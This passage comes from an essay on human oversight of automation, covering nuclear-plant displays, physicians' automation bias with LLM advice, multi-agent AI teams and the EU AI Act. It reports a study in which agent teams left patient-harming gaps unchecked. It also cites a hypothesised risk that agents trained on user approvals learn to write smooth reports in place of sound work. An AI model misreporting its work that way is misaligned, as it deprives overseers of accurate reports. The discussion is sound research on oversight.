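The operator closed the block valve anyway, as a precaution, just as Mehler had, and this stopped the leak. His training since Three Mile Island may have made him more willing to do so, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

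The symptom-based procedure told the crew to cool the core by injecting water and letting it escape through the relief valve once both steam generators had nearly dried out, but the shift supervisor held back. Following it would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and meant a long clean-up, and he expected to have the normal water supply back soon. He was right, because his crew restarted the emergency pumps by hand, and the core was not damaged. A longer delay could have been dangerous, and it came from his reluctance to contaminate the building, not from a wrong diagnosis.

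American nuclear plants had one meltdown in several hundred reactor-years of operation up to 1979, and have had none in more than 4,000 reactor-years since. This suggests the changes helped as a whole, although one accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier rate. The record can't show which changes mattered, because plants made so many at once.

### Drawing the relations between readings

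Most displays added after 1979 each show one additional quantity. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, aims to show how the quantities constrain each other. The designer works out which physical laws the process must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, then displays the readings so that operators can see when the readings are inconsistent with those laws.

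For the tank in the first section, the screen could show the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. A vertical line means the flows are equal and the level should be steady. If the level rises while the line is vertical, either the tank has another source of water or an instrument is wrong. A similar display at Texas City would have shown far more liquid entering the tower than leaving it, next to a level reading that was falling.

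Ecological displays need enough sensors, which add to their cost. The graphical display in Reising and Sanderson's pasteurizer experiment was ecological, and students using it got most diagnoses right only when they also had the full set of sensors.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had six people run a small simulated water-heating process almost daily for six months, three with an ecological display and three with an ordinary one that showed the equipment and its settings. On normal runs, the two groups were about equally fast on average, but the group with the ordinary display was less consistent. Even after more than five months, its members occasionally took over twice as long as usual. With only three people in each group, some of this difference could be due to the people rather than the displays.

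Results with licensed operators were more mixed. Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays against two other designs in a full nuclear simulator. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness of the situation in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. The displays gave no consistent advantage when a procedure was available, and operators did worse with them on some individual measures. This is useful evidence for unfamiliar faults, where Three Mile Island's crew had most needed help, but better awareness in a simulator doesn't show that the displays would prevent an accident.

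### A traffic light beside the advice

Designers of AI aids can also try to repair the display. After Qazi and colleagues had shown that planted errors lowered physicians' scores, some of the same researchers tested a warning cue in the trial they call *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw two additions:

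- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests
- a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models

The physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95 percent interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points on average, but we can't tell from the overall score whether it did. We also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because no group saw only one of them.

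According to the trial's registration, red means that the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means that it is above that but below 100 percent, and green means that all three are fully confident. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the models rating the advice also gave it.

The light can itself mislead. It correctly shows how confident the models are, but a physician may take it to show whether the recommendation is right. Confidence will match correctness if the models can recognize the errors. That was probably easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately. Language models trained on similar material may naturally make the same mistakes and all be confident in them.

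The table shows the difference with made-up numbers. An aid gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the light turns red for 90 of the 900 correct ones.

| Kind of error | Wrong recommendations that turn the light red | Chance that advice is wrong if the light is red | Chance that advice is wrong if it is not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the raters usually recognize | 80 of 100 | 47% | 2.4% |
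| Errors the raters often share | 30 of 100 | 25% | 8% |

In the second row, a light that isn't red lowers the chance of an error only from 10 to 8 percent. A physician who has learned to check only the red cases would miss 70 of the 100 errors.

The high error rate in the trial also made red lights more likely to be correct than they would normally be. If half of all recommendations were wrong and the light caught 80 percent of those errors, 89 percent of red lights would be correct, compared with 47 percent in the first row. Physicians in ordinary practice would therefore see more false warnings, and might learn to ignore them as operators do with nuisance alarms.

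### Deciding first

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often the AI's advice changed someone's mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways to slow people down, with 199 participants who chose ingredients to replace in meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a practical problem for companies that want people to use their products.

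Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording the provisional answer did not make them slower.

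Whether deciding before seeing the aid's recommendation is worthwhile depends on how good the aid is. Suppose that, in yes-or-no cases, deciding first makes people 5 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation. With an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, they would reject 45 more correct recommendations in 1,000 cases and only 5 more wrong ones. With an aid that is right half the time, the two effects would cancel out. Deciding first makes more sense where a mistake caused by the aid is much worse than one it prevents, or where people need to keep up their own skills.

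### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation helps users reject wrong advice only if they check the advice, and people are more willing to check when it is easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made checking much easier than solving the maze. Explanations had little effect when the maze was easy enough to solve unaided or when the explanation was hard to follow. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

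A line drawn through a maze is a good explanation in this sense because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A citation can be nearly as good if it leads to a short passage that settles the question. A heat map over an X-ray is harder to use, since a radiologist who sees the right area highlighted still has to decide whether the lung has collapsed. Participants solving mazes also had everything they needed on the screen, while doctors making a diagnosis seldom do.

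### AI agents that review other AI agents

If people have too little time to check an AI's work, an organization may have other AIs check it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents act as safely as one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000.

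No program could do both. Twenty-eight of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, at $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge:

average cost = (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between saving money and catching sepsis. In the ordinary team, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1.

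The team's agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and fix it. Each agent could do its own part correctly while none of them checked the whole program. The technicians at Beznau had missed a wiring error in the same way, by testing a circuit in two halves.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviews. In some teams each coding agent had its own reviewer, in others the coding agents reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

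The largest improvement came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, letting it change any part, and having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The next table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team across five models, and how much of it remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

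| Arrangement | Improvement in share of sepsis cases caught | Improvement left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

Checking seems to explain most of the benefit of a safety lead but almost none of the benefit of the document, which probably helped by making the agents more cautious. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the checking, so this explanation is less certain than the improvements. The explanation was also much weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap between a team and a single agent.

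The results show that an AI reviewer's approval is weak evidence that anyone has tested the whole system. They don't show that reviewers *cause* agents to check less, because this analysis excluded the teams with reviewers. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' agents may behave differently.

The successful safety lead could change the work directly, a power the NRC did not give its shift technical advisors, who have to persuade the supervisor.

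### A legal duty to oversee AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain "aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

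These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities. A hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic aid for years without Article 14 applying to it.

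Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it, since wrong advice misled both the students in Skitka's study, who knew their aid was imperfect, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study, who had been trained in AI.

Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that companies and regulators tell people to check an AI agent's work but give them few means to do it. The agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to pursue a goal, judge each step and foresee the consequences, often by answering a long series of approval requests. The user soon approves these without much thought, and also gets less practice at the underlying work, a problem Bainbridge described earlier.

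They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth reports instead of doing work that would pass a careful check. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not something they have observed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs in order to act: authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and an intervention that is available in time. A person can meet most of these conditions and still fail. The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority and a working switch to close the block valve, but misunderstood the situation. The supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1985 had a procedure for the situation, but was reluctant to follow it.

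Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including breaks, rotating people between jobs, regular practice without AI, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. Their position paper does not test these remedies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on overseeing AI consists of artificial checking tasks or general theory, so better evidence may take time.

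One of their proposals would produce such evidence. An organization can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 percent. The organization has to remove every planted error afterwards, and natural errors may be harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse such monitoring to judge employees' performance. Pooling the results of several overseers would reduce that risk and give a more precise estimate.
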